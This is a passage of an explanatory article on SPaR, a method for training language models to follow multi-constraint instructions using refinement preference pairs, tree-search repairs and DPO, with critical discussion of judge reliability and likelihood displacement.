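# SPaR: training language models to follow instructions by self-play and tree-search refinement

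## What SPaR is for: preference pairs that differ in too many ways

SPaR, short for "self-play with tree-search refinement", is a method for training a language model to follow instructions more exactly. Ten researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models, posted the paper online on 16 December 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) claim that a model learns to follow instructions better by comparing a failed answer with a repaired copy of it than by comparing two answers written independently. Their best-known result is that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on the IFEval test after three rounds of this training.

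### Instructions with several constraints

People often ask language models for a particular form as well as a topic. Someone might ask for an email to a landlord about a broken boiler, in under 150 words, without commas, and ending with a particular sentence. That request contains one task and three constraints, where a constraint is one checkable demand in an instruction. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built IFEval from constraints like these in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They listed 25 types that a short program can check, including word counts, forbidden words and a fixed closing phrase, and wrote 541 prompts that each contain at least one.

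An otherwise good answer can still fail. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting asterisks make an exact text match fail. They added a looser score that strips such formatting. The prompt-level score also counts a prompt as passed only if the answer meets every constraint in it. On the strict score, GPT-4 in late 2023 met 83.6% of the individual constraints but met every constraint in only 76.9% of the prompts.

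The more constraints a prompt has, the less likely a model is to meet them all. A model that meets each constraint with probability 0.9, independently, will meet all of them 73% of the time when there are three and 35% of the time when there are ten. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, by Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), tested models with 500 required keywords in a single business report. The best of the 20 models they tried in mid-2025 reached 68% accuracy.

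So an answer that passes may differ from one that fails by only a few words out of several hundred, and the training has to teach the model that those words matter.

### From example answers to preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token.

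The simplest way to teach a model new behaviour is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to give them a higher probability. Every token in an example carries the same weight. If the instruction is to end a story with a particular sentence, SFT trains the model on the plot as much as on the required ending, and it includes no examples of failed answers.

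A preference pair supplies the missing contrast with two answers to one instruction, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Training a language model on such pairs used to take two further stages. Developers first trained a separate reward model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores without letting it drift too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss, the quantity that training reduces.

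The derivation is short in outline, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it in full. The reinforcement-learning problem has an exact solution, in which the best model takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Solving that equation for the reward gives two terms. One is a constant, $\beta$, times the logarithm of a ratio: the best model's probability for the answer over the starting model's. The other depends on the prompt alone. A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the prompt's term cancels, and no separate reward model is necessary. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

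$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big], \qquad r = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

- $x$ is the instruction and $y$ an answer to it. The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the values of $r$ for those two answers. The difference of logarithms in $r$ is the same as the logarithm of the ratio described above.
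- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy. In SPaR it is the model as it stood at the start of the current round.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how tightly training ties the policy to the reference. A larger value keeps the two closer together.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.
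- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs in the training data.

At the first step the policy and the reference are the same model, so $r_w$ and $r_l$ are both 0, and so is the difference inside $\sigma$. Since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, the loss is $-\log(1/2) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$ for every pair. The training guide by walkinglabs notes that the logged loss in DPO runs often starts near 0.69 for this reason.

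Suppose that training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value SPaR uses, the difference inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, and the loss on that pair drops to 0.474. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had risen by 5 and the rejected one had not changed, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes, each measured over the whole answer.

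### Two fairy tales and one last sentence

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request for a story whose last sentence must be "The devil is in the details". Earlier self-improvement methods would have a model answer this several times independently, then mark a better answer as chosen and a worse one as rejected. One answer might be Little Red Riding Hood and another Hansel and Gretel, with only the first ending on the required sentence.

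DPO raises the probability of the whole Red Riding Hood text relative to the whole Hansel and Gretel text. If each story is 300 tokens long, the closing sentence takes up fewer than ten of them. The loss can fall a long way because words like "wolf" and "grandmother" become more likely and "gingerbread" less likely, even if the required ending hardly becomes more likely. The plot is an interfering factor, meaning a difference between the two answers that is unrelated to whether they follow the instruction. Tone and word choice can also be interfering factors.

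A repaired answer avoids this. Take the Hansel and Gretel story that failed, keep the story, and change only its ending. Write $s$ for the shared story, $e^{+}$ for the required ending and $e^{-}$ for the ending that failed. Because log-probabilities add up token by token, the shared story contributes the same amount to both answers and drops out:

$$\log \pi(s\,e^{+}\mid x) - \log \pi(s\,e^{-}\mid x) = \log \pi(e^{+}\mid x, s) - \log \pi(e^{-}\mid x, s)$$

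This holds for both the policy and the reference. The loss on such a pair can fall only if the required ending becomes more likely, relative to the failed ending, after the same story. A preference pair like this, whose chosen answer is a repaired version of the rejected one, is called a refinement pair.

In practice, the cancellation is exact only up to the first changed word, since every later word follows a slightly different text. A ban on commas may force edits in every sentence. Cheng and colleagues measured the average textual similarity of the two answers at 0.90 for refinement pairs and 0.85 for independent samples, a smaller gap than the fairy tales suggest. Two answers from one model are evidently already quite similar, at least on that measure.

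A fair objection to this argument is that much of the noise from differing plots should average out over thousands of pairs, since no fairy tale wins consistently. But the noise still reduces how much the model learns from a given number of pairs, and a difference that correlates with success doesn't average out. If short stories reached their required ending more often than long ones, the model would learn to write short stories. Cheng and colleagues studied how much this matters in practice by constructing artificial pairs.

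D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues had already argued in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (August 2024) that paired answers differ in "spurious" ways and that minimal revisions give a clearer signal. In their method, the model in training writes an answer and the stronger GPT-4-Turbo lightly revises it for clarity, correctness and engagement. They compared four datasets built on the same 32,000 prompts, and the one with revised pairs produced the best model. Cheng and colleagues do not cite this work. Their contribution is more in using a copy of the model in training to make the repairs, and in the search that makes difficult repairs succeed.

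Smaller differences are not always better. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites an earlier observation that DPO can lose accuracy on pairs whose answers differ by only a few edits. This is probably because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Training can lower the chosen answer's probability too, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster, and it is hard to push two nearly identical texts in opposite directions. Lambert describes this fall in *Lecture 6*, a set of course slides from 2026, and says that some practitioners counter it by adding an SFT term on the chosen answer. SPaR includes a small SFT term of this kind. The same slides describe DPO today as a way to get a solid model but not the best one, because most labs now have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

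### The actor, the refiner and the cycle

SPaR uses two copies of one model to produce refinement pairs, so no person or stronger model has to repair each answer. One copy, the actor, answers instructions and is the model that the training is meant to improve. The other, the refiner, judges the actor's answers and rewrites the ones that fail. For models under 10 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues first fine-tune each copy separately on examples from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the copies already differ when the cycle begins. The larger LLaMA3-70B-Instruct fills both roles without this initial fine-tuning.

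One round runs as follows:

1. The actor writes several answers to each instruction.
2. The refiner judges every answer and picks out those that break a constraint.
3. Starting from a failed answer, the refiner tries out rewrites in a branching search until it judges one of them correct.
4. DPO trains the actor on the pairs, with the repaired answer as chosen and the failed one as rejected.
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the refiner on its own successful repairs and on judgments that agree with a majority vote.

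The updated actor and refiner then start the next round, and SPaR runs three.

The term "self-play" in SPaR's name comes from game-playing programs such as TD-Gammon (backgammon) and AlphaGo Zero (Go), which improved by playing against copies of themselves in games where one side's win is the other's loss. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies a fairly literal version of this contest to text. In its method, SPIN, the older version of a model writes answers meant to pass for human ones, and the new version learns to tell them from real human answers. The process settles when there is no difference left to detect.

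The actor and refiner in SPaR don't compete: the actor gains nothing by fooling the refiner, nor does the refiner gain when the actor fails. Cheng and colleagues write of a model "playing against itself", but "self-training with two roles" would describe the method about as well. Both roles start from the same model, and each supplies the other's training data. The refiner learns from repairing the actor's failed answers, and the repaired answers become the chosen ones in the actor's preference pairs.

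In SPaR, the refiner judges which answers failed and which repairs succeeded, so a mistake can put a faulty answer on the chosen side of a preference pair. Board games don't have this problem because their rules determine who won, regardless of the players' skill.

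## Finding failed answers and repairing them by tree search

To make a refinement pair, SPaR needs an instruction that the actor fails to follow. Everyday chat requests seldom contain enough constraints to cause such failures, so Cheng and colleagues first made existing requests harder.

### The instructions

SPaR takes about 50,000 seed prompts from Infinity-Instruct, a public collection of ten million conversations, after filtering it by length, keywords and overlap between prompts. For each seed, it picks one main constraint from a taxonomy of constraint types, because without a taxonomy a model tends to keep adding the same few kinds. A strong language model then rewrites the prompt with that constraint and one to three others. The model is instructed to prioritize constraints other than length, and to return only the word "None" if the seed is a mathematics or coding problem or the constraints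 would conflict.

This process produced about 43,000 prompts. Cheng and colleagues used 8,000 to start training the actor, 5,000 to start training the refiner, and 10,000 in each of the three rounds. All the prompts existed before the first round, so the instructions do not get harder as the actor improves.

### The teacher's examples

In the initial fine-tuning of the smaller models, the actor trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers to the 8,000 prompts. To train the refiner, Cheng and colleagues sampled answers from this actor and had GPT-4o-mini judge them. The roughly 9,000 judgments each contain an explanation and a verdict on whether the answer follows the instruction. GPT-4o-mini then corrected the failed answers with "minimal revisions", and the refiner also trained on about 3,000 of these corrections.

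Those 3,000 examples are important because the refiner's prompts never call for a small change. The printed judging prompt requires a check of each constraint and a final yes or no. The refining prompt requires a reflection and then a rewrite that will "meet all the constraints in the Prompt". A completely new story would satisfy that requirement. An 8B refiner avoids writing one only because it was trained on GPT-4o-mini's corrections.

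LLaMA3-70B-Instruct skips this stage, so it never trains on those corrections. The word "refine" may be enough to get a model of that size to make small edits, but nothing enforces them. The search accepts any rewrite that passes, and later rounds train the 70B refiner on its own accepted repairs, including any large ones. Cheng and colleagues don't report a separate similarity figure for the 70B model's refinement pairs, so we don't know how small its edits were.

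### Judging by majority vote

The refiner judges each of the actor's answers five times, and the majority verdict counts. When it repairs an answer, the refiner works from the explanation in one judgment, chosen at random from those that agree with the majority.

Voting improves the refiner's accuracy only a little. On the harder part of LLMBar, a test of judging described below, the 8B refiner after SFT was right 63.9% of the time with one judgment, 64.7% with five votes and 65.8% with nine. If five judgments were independent and each was right 64% of the time, the majority would be right about 75% of the time. So the refiner probably tends to repeat the same mistake on the same answer, which voting can't fix.

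Voting has mixed results with newer models too. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judge models rank several answers to one instruction, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human labels. Five votes raised the score of GLM-4.6, a large open model, from 0.422 to 0.484, but raised the score of the smaller Qwen-3-32B only from 0.285 to 0.296.

The refiner does more harm by failing a correct answer than by passing a faulty one. The correct answer can end up as the rejected response in a pair, and DPO then trains the actor away from it. If the refiner passes a faulty answer, SPaR only loses a chance to make a pair.

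### A search tree for the story

A single rewrite often doesn't fix a failed answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore let the refiner try several rewrites, judge each one, and rewrite those that fail. The attempts form a tree, with the actor's original answer at the root.

The following invented search starts from the Hansel and Gretel story that had to end with "The devil is in the details". The refiner writes two repairs of each failed answer.

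| Answer | Repaired from | How the story now ends | Refiner's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | – | The children never ate gingerbread again. | Fails |
| A | Root | The devil is in the details. The End. | Fails |
| B | Root | "The devil is in the details," said Gretel, and they ran home. | Fails |
| A1 | A | The devil is in the details. | Passes |
| A2 | A | The devil was in the details. | Fails |

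Breadth-first search works through the tree level by level. It tries A and B, finds that both fail, then moves on to the repairs of both and ends with A1. Depth-first search follows one branch down before it tries another, so it could go from the root to A and end with A1 without ever repairing B.

The actor's preference pair consists of the root and A1, with A1 as the chosen answer. The refiner's training example from the same tree has answer A and the judgment on A as its input, and A1 as its target. The refiner therefore learns the last step of the repair, starting from an answer that was already nearly right.

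Each search had a budget of 15, but the average search expanded about 3.7 nodes, where a node is one answer in the tree. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the average fell from 4.3 in the first round to 3.7 in the second and 3.4 in the third. Cheng and colleagues attribute the fall to the model getting stronger, but the average would also fall if the refiner had started accepting answers more easily.

In the paper's text, the search runs until it finds a correct answer, but the printed algorithms work differently. The breadth-first one goes through every level down to the depth limit and returns the highest-scoring answer on the last level, even if it found a correct answer earlier. The depth-first one goes deeper into answers that score below a threshold, which makes sense if a low score means that an answer still needs repair. But it records an output only once it has passed the depth limit, and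 no line saves an answer that scores well, so followed literally it would discard A1.

The reported averages fit the text better. A tree with two branches per answer and three levels has 14 answers below the root, so a search that always ran to the end would expand far more than 3.7 nodes. Cheng and colleagues' search probably stopped early, and the printed versions probably contain slips.

### How often the repairs succeed

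To test the repairs, Cheng and colleagues set aside 200 failed answers from the data that GPT-4o-mini had corrected. They compared five ways of repairing them and had GPT-4o and the 8B refiner trained through round three judge the results.

| Method | Success judged by GPT-4o (%) | Success judged by the final refiner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (greedy decoding) | 69.5 | 65.0 |
| Iterative refinement | 71.0 | 82.0 |
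| Best of N | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Breadth-first search | 79.0 | 90.5 |
| Depth-first search | 79.0 | 90.0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it gives one fixed attempt. Iterative refinement repeatedly repairs the latest attempt, while best-of-N makes several separate repairs and keeps one. Every method except greedy decoding had the same budget.

GPT-4o judged that tree search repaired 158 of the 200 answers and best-of-N repaired 148. The gain is useful but not decisive, since chance could easily move either score by about three percentage points. Tree search's lead of 19 answers over a single attempt is more convincing.

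### Retraining the refiner

At the end of each round, SPaR trains the refiner by rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which is SFT on a model's own outputs that passed a check. Here the check is the refiner's own judgment, whereas in mathematics it can be a comparison with a known answer. Each round supplies about 10,000 examples, of which 4,000 are successful repairs and the rest are majority judgments, balanced between passes and fails.

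Cheng and colleagues tested how well the refiner judges answers using LLMBar, a set of 419 test items divided into "natural" items, which come from ordinary use, and "adversarial" items, which include bad answers that look good. The original task is to pick the better of two answers, but they changed it to a yes-or-no verdict on one answer at a time, where guessing would be right about half the time.

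| Starting model | Untrained accuracy (%) | After SFT (%) | After round three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 53.8 | 65.5 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 65.9 | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 70.6 | – | 72.3 |

Most of the 8B refiner's improvement came from its teacher, GPT-4o-mini. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's examples added 11.7 points, and the three rounds of self-training added 2.8. The 70B model gives the clearest evidence that self-training helps on its own, because it had no teacher at this stage and still gained 1.7 points.

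GPT-4o-mini scored 67.4% on the same test, so the final 8B refiner overtook its teacher by 0.9 points. The lead comes entirely from the adversarial items, where the refiner scored 67.8% and GPT-4o-mini 65.7%. On natural items, GPT-4o-mini was ahead by 74.5% to 70.5%. Among the adversarial items, the refiner led by 8.7 points on the handwritten ones but trailed by 4.5 on another group. Cheng and colleagues take the overall lead as a sign that the teacher's data does not limit how far the refiner can improve through self-training, but a lead this small and uneven is weak support for that claim.

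Tree search seems to help the refiner judge answers better. When Cheng and colleagues removed it from the training, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on adversarial items and 0.5 on natural ones. The first drop would put the refiner at 63.5%, slightly below its 64.7% before self-training. Their plausible explanation is that a search tree contains many nearly identical answers with opposite verdicts, like A and A1 above, which are good practice for spotting subtle failures. Training for only one round lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on adversarial items and 0.5 on natural ones.

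### When the refiner marks its own repairs

The breadth-first repairs had a success rate of 90.5% when the final refiner judged them and 79.0% when GPT-4o did. Cheng and colleagues call the gap a potential "self-evaluation bias".

The repair results point to a more specific cause than a model's preference for its own writing, which is what that phrase suggests. On single attempts the refiner was stricter than GPT-4o, approving 65.0% of repairs against GPT-4o's 69.5%. It was more generous than GPT-4o only where its verdicts could influence which repair to keep or when to stop. Tree search stops once the refiner approves an answer, so it also selects answers that the refiner approves by mistake.

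Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the refiner passes every correct repair and also passes 20% of the wrong ones.

- On a hard set of instructions, 30% of repairs are right. Out of 100 repairs, the refiner passes 30 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so 68% of the accepted repairs are right.
- On an easy set, 70% of repairs are right. The refiner passes 70 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted repairs are right.

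With the same judge, the training data for hard instructions therefore contains a much larger share of wrong repairs, and tree search adds more hard instructions to the data. With one attempt each, 100 hard and 100 easy instructions would yield 120 accepted repairs, of which 83% would be right. With enough attempts, nearly all 200 would yield an accepted repair, and about 80% of those would be right. In this example, search produces much more data with slightly lower accuracy, which looks worthwhile. It would be less worthwhile if the refiner consistently misread a particular constraint, because the search could then continue until it found an answer with exactly that fault.

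The claim that the refiner's repairs eventually match GPT-4o-mini's may also rest on an unequal comparison. Judged by GPT-4o, the 8B refiner's success rate was 73.5% after SFT, then 77.5%, 74.5% and 79.0% after the three rounds, and GPT-4o-mini also scored 79.0%. But the refiner's round-three scores from the two judges, 79.0% and 90.5%, are identical to those for breadth-first search in the comparison of repair methods, so they apparently come from search. Cheng and colleagues do not state how many attempts GPT-4o-mini had. If it had only one, the fairer figure for the refiner would be 69.5%, nearly ten points below its teacher's.

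### How reliable are model judges?

GPT-4o's 79.0% is itself based on a model's judgments, and later work gives reasons to doubt it. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on 3,486 decisions about whether an answer met a single requirement. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails) was 84.4% on the easier cases and 56.0% on the harder ones, where guessing gives 50%. Pan and colleagues built the harder set from decisions on which four judge models kept disagreeing. Two reasoning models then supplied the reference labels. In a sample of 160 labels from the whole test, 85% matched human judgments.

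GPT-4o may also grade too leniently. Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same answers against a whole checklist at once, without written reasoning. The answers scored 80% when GPT-4o graded them and 55% when GPT-5.1 did. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 25 points to 12 when the models graded one requirement at a time and explained each decision. If GPT-4o was similarly lenient with SPaR's repairs, fewer than 79% of them were correct.

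SPaR's refiner reasons step by step but checks all the constraints in one pass. Checking them separately might make it more accurate. In Pan and colleagues' tests, judging each requirement separately raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 69.9% to 77.4% and GPT-4.1 from 70.4% to 82.2%, with reasoning in both cases. This takes one model call per requirement, and the calls add up quickly in a tree search with five votes per answer.

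Small models are especially poor at noticing failures. Wen and colleagues collected 6,011 answers to 842 instructions and had people label most of them, with scripts for constraints that a program could check. They then tested how well judges identified violated constraints, using F1, which combines the share of violations that a judge catches with the share of its complaints that are justified. A perfect judge would score 1. People scored 0.744, Gemini-3-Pro 0.681 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 0.297. SPaR started from the predecessor of this Llama model and trained it to judge answers, so SPaR's final refiner would probably do better. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored only 0.335, which suggests that size alone would not have solved the problem for SPaR's 70B version.

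Wen and colleagues also found that strong models now get nearly all of LLMBar's original comparisons right, so the final refiner's 68.3% on a yes-or-no version of that test is modest. They found that answers from stronger models are harder to judge. If this holds within SPaR, the refiner's task gets harder each time the actor improves.

A judge of this quality can still be good enough to train on. In *SEIF*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) had a model grade its own answers during reinforcement learning, and updated the judge from the latest version of the model. The judge's agreement with human labels barely changed over three rounds, with accuracy between 0.73 and 0.74 and F1 between 0.70 and 0.72. That test used answers from a fixed model, so it would not have detected the kind of selection that occurs in SPaR's search. When people compared the final answers directly, they still preferred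 the trained model in 62.8% of comparisons and the original in 19.7%.

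## Training the actor on the repaired answers

SPaR gets about 5,000 refinement pairs for the actor from the 10,000 prompts in each round. Training on them takes only about 156 updates. Cheng and colleagues ran all their experiments on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs.

### The training recipe

The settings keep the changes in each round small:

- The reference model is reset to the current actor every round. DPO therefore limits how far the actor moves within a round, but the actor can drift further from the original model with each new one.
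- $\beta$ is 0.1. At this value, the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has to widen by 10 before the loss on a pair drops from 0.693 to 0.313.
- The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is $2\times10^{-7}$. This is a tenth of the rate in the actor's initial fine-tuning.
- Training goes through the pairs once (one epoch) in batches of 32. Averaging over a batch smooths out the quirks of single pairs, and a single pass limits how closely the actor can fit them.
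- An SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.1, rewards the actor for making the repaired answer more likely in absolute terms.

Cheng and colleagues added the SFT loss for "training stability". They credit the idea to *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), which describes how the developers of the ChatGLM chat service used regularization during training to stop its models from forgetting earlier skills.

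### Evidence that the kind of pair matters

To test their central claim, Cheng and colleagues made up two tasks in which they could control how the answers in a pair differed.

In one task, the model has to write a letter a given number of times, such as "a" twelve times, in either upper or lower case. The rejected answer is always lowercase. The chosen answer is also lowercase in refinement pairs, but uppercase in "interfering" pairs. Models trained on interfering pairs quickly learned to write capitals, but did worse at the task itself than models trained on refinement pairs.

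The other task is to write a story with given first and last sentences. The rejected story lacks one of them. In refinement pairs, the chosen response is the same story with both sentences included, while in interfering pairs it is a different story with both sentences. Training on refinement pairs improved the model, but training on interfering pairs left it worse than before.

The letter task is a harsher test than ordinary sampling because the right answer is in capitals in every pair, so the model can reduce the loss by changing case without learning to count. The story task is closer to practice, but its result is odd, because random differences in plot should slow learning rather than reverse it. Perhaps the chosen stories differed from the rejected ones in some consistent way.

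Cheng and colleagues ran a more realistic test on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct by removing parts of SPaR and measuring the results on IFEval and FollowBench. FollowBench has 820 instructions with softer constraints, such as style, and a model does part of the grading. The IFEval column below gives the share of prompts for which the response met every constraint under strict scoring.

| Version of the actor | IFEval (%) | FollowBench (%) |
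|---|---|---|
| Full SPaR, three rounds | 78.0 | 68.8 |
| Without repeated rounds | 77.1 | 66.8 |
| Without tree search | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| Without refinement | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| Before DPO | 73.4 | 66.8 |

Removing refinement lowers scores the most, by 2.6 points on IFEval and 3.1 on FollowBench. The IFEval drop is more than half of what DPO had added, and the FollowBench drop leaves the actor below its starting score.

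However, removing tree search lowers the scores by 2.0 and 1.7 points, even though the remaining pairs presumably still consist of failed answers and their repairs. On IFEval, repairs made without the search preserve only 0.6 of the 2.6 points gained, but they should preserve most of the gain if it came mainly from the closeness of the two answers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that without the search there are fewer pairs, and fewer difficult ones. The same could be true without refinement, since independent sampling can't produce a pair for an instruction that the actor fails every time. Repairs seem to help, but perhaps as much by covering hard instructions as by removing interfering factors.

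Without repeated rounds, the actor scores 0.9 points lower on IFEval and 2.0 points lower on FollowBench. This version differs from the actor after round one, which scored 75.8% and 67.5%, and may have trained on all the data at once. If so, more than half of the later rounds' gain on IFEval came from the extra data.

These differences are small in absolute terms. On IFEval's 541 prompts, 2.6 points is 14 prompts and 0.9 points is five. Cheng and colleagues give one score for each version, without a margin of error.

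### How close are the pairs?

Cheng and colleagues report a "string-level similarity" of 0.90 for refinement pairs and 0.85 for independent samples, but the scores are hard to interpret because they don't name the formula. If the scores measure the share of matching text, a 300-token story would differ from its repair in 30 tokens and from an independent sample in 45. Refinement would then reduce the distracting differences by a third, but 30 tokens would still be several times the length of the required closing sentence.

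D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found a similarly small gap in their data. They measured token overlap between two answers as the number of tokens found in both divided by the number found in either. The overlap averaged 43% for revised pairs and 39% for independent samples from one model, but only 24% when a stronger model wrote the chosen answer from scratch.

An average like this doesn't show which changes are useful. The case for refinement pairs depends more on the kind of difference between the responses than on the amount, because most changes in a repair may concern the failed constraint, while most differences between independent samples may be unrelated to it.

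### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Training on near-identical pairs can also make the chosen answer less likely, because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.474 if the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 3, and it is the same if they fall by 2 and 7. In the second case, the chosen answer is only about 0.14 times as likely as before, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair.

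*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this "likelihood displacement". The researchers produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

Suppose the failed story in a refinement pair ends with "The devil was in the details" and the repair changes "was" to "is". The changed word gives a useful signal. But "in the details" appears in both answers, so DPO raises its probability after "is" and lowers it after "was". The model's internal state is nearly the same in both places, so an update aimed at one also affects the other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which a single update that made one answer more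 likely also raised the probability of answers with a similar meaning. This spillover may be a cause of displacement.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the downward push can then become the stronger one because the loss depends on logarithms. Lowering a probability from 0.02 to 0.01 changes its logarithm as much as raising another from 0.4 to 0.8. Once the rejected answer is unlikely, making it even less likely is an easy way to reduce the loss.

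*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to DPO's derivation. The derivation penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model on any possible answer, but the paper proves that the same loss follows if the penalty covers only the answers in the training data. If some answer outside the data earns at least as high a reward, which is very likely, the best solution to that narrower problem cuts the probability of each answer in the data to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its starting value.

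They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries for four epochs. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, but in 34.7% after four. With their alternative loss, SquaredPO, which ties an answer more tightly to the reference model as the answer becomes less likely, the trained model's win rate stayed near 51%. These results suggest that SPaR's single epoch per round is sensible, although displacement could still build up over three rounds.

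### Are refinement pairs especially at risk?

Similar wording alone is not enough to cause displacement. Pal and colleagues (2024) suggested that pairs differing by only a few edits cause it. Razin and colleagues tested this by sorting pairs from a standard preference dataset by edit distance, taking five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and training models on each group. Edit distance didn't predict displacement, and in most groups the chosen answers became more likely.

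A score based on the model's internal representations predicted it well. For each answer, Razin and colleagues add up the vectors that the model computes at successive tokens. If $h^{+}$ is the sum for the chosen answer and $h^{-}$ the sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h^{+}, h^{-}\rangle - \lVert h^{+}\rVert^2,$$

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums. Chosen answers in high-scoring pairs became less likely, and those in low-scoring pairs became more likely.

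Two identical answers would score zero. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often the longer one, so refinement pairs may be most at risk when the repair shortens the answer, for example to meet a word limit. This is a guess, since nobody has published these scores for SPaR's data.

Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to other good answers, and Razin and colleagues think it often does when training improves general instruction following. In one example from *AIPO* (2024), a variant of DPO improved a model even though both answers in its pairs became less likely. But when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training made some refusals less likely, and the probability moved to harmful answers.

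Cheng and colleagues don't report whether the chosen answers became more or less likely during training. The actor's scores rose, so any drop in their likelihood was probably mostly harmless.

### What the SFT term adds

The added SFT term raises the chosen answer's probability, whatever happens to the rejected one. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) tested such a term on grade-school mathematics problems. Plain DPO made the chosen answers less likely, while adding the SFT term made them more likely and improved accuracy. SFT alone raised the probability of the rejected answers almost as much as that of the chosen ones, so both parts of the loss were useful. The combination has since become routine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that TRL, an open-source training library, offers it as a setting.

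How much the term helps SPaR depends on a detail. If it uses the log-probability of the whole answer, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - 0.1\,\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The two cases with a DPO loss of 0.474 then have different total losses. The chosen answer's log-probability is 4 lower in the bad case than in the good one, which adds a large penalty of 0.4 to the bad case's loss.

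But the SFT formula that Cheng and colleagues give for the initial fine-tuning averages over the answer's tokens. They do not state whether the SFT term in the actor's loss does the same. If it does, the penalty on a 300-token answer shrinks to about 0.0013, which would hardly prevent displacement, and the low learning rate and short training probably protected the actor more than the SFT term did.

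Even a strong SFT term may not be the best remedy. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate more.

### Close pairs with a different loss

The results of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give reason for caution about combining revised pairs with plain DPO. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the largest gain, in percentage points, among the 18 checkpoints saved in each training run.

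| Pairs | Loss | June 2024 questions | August 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | DPO | 0.55 | 5.05 |
| Independent | DPO | 4.00 | 5.20 |
| Revised | APO-zero | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Independent | APO-zero | 4.65 | 5.35 |

With DPO, the revised pairs did much worse than independent samples on the June questions and about equally well on the August ones. They came out ahead only with APO-zero, a loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed themselves:

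$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

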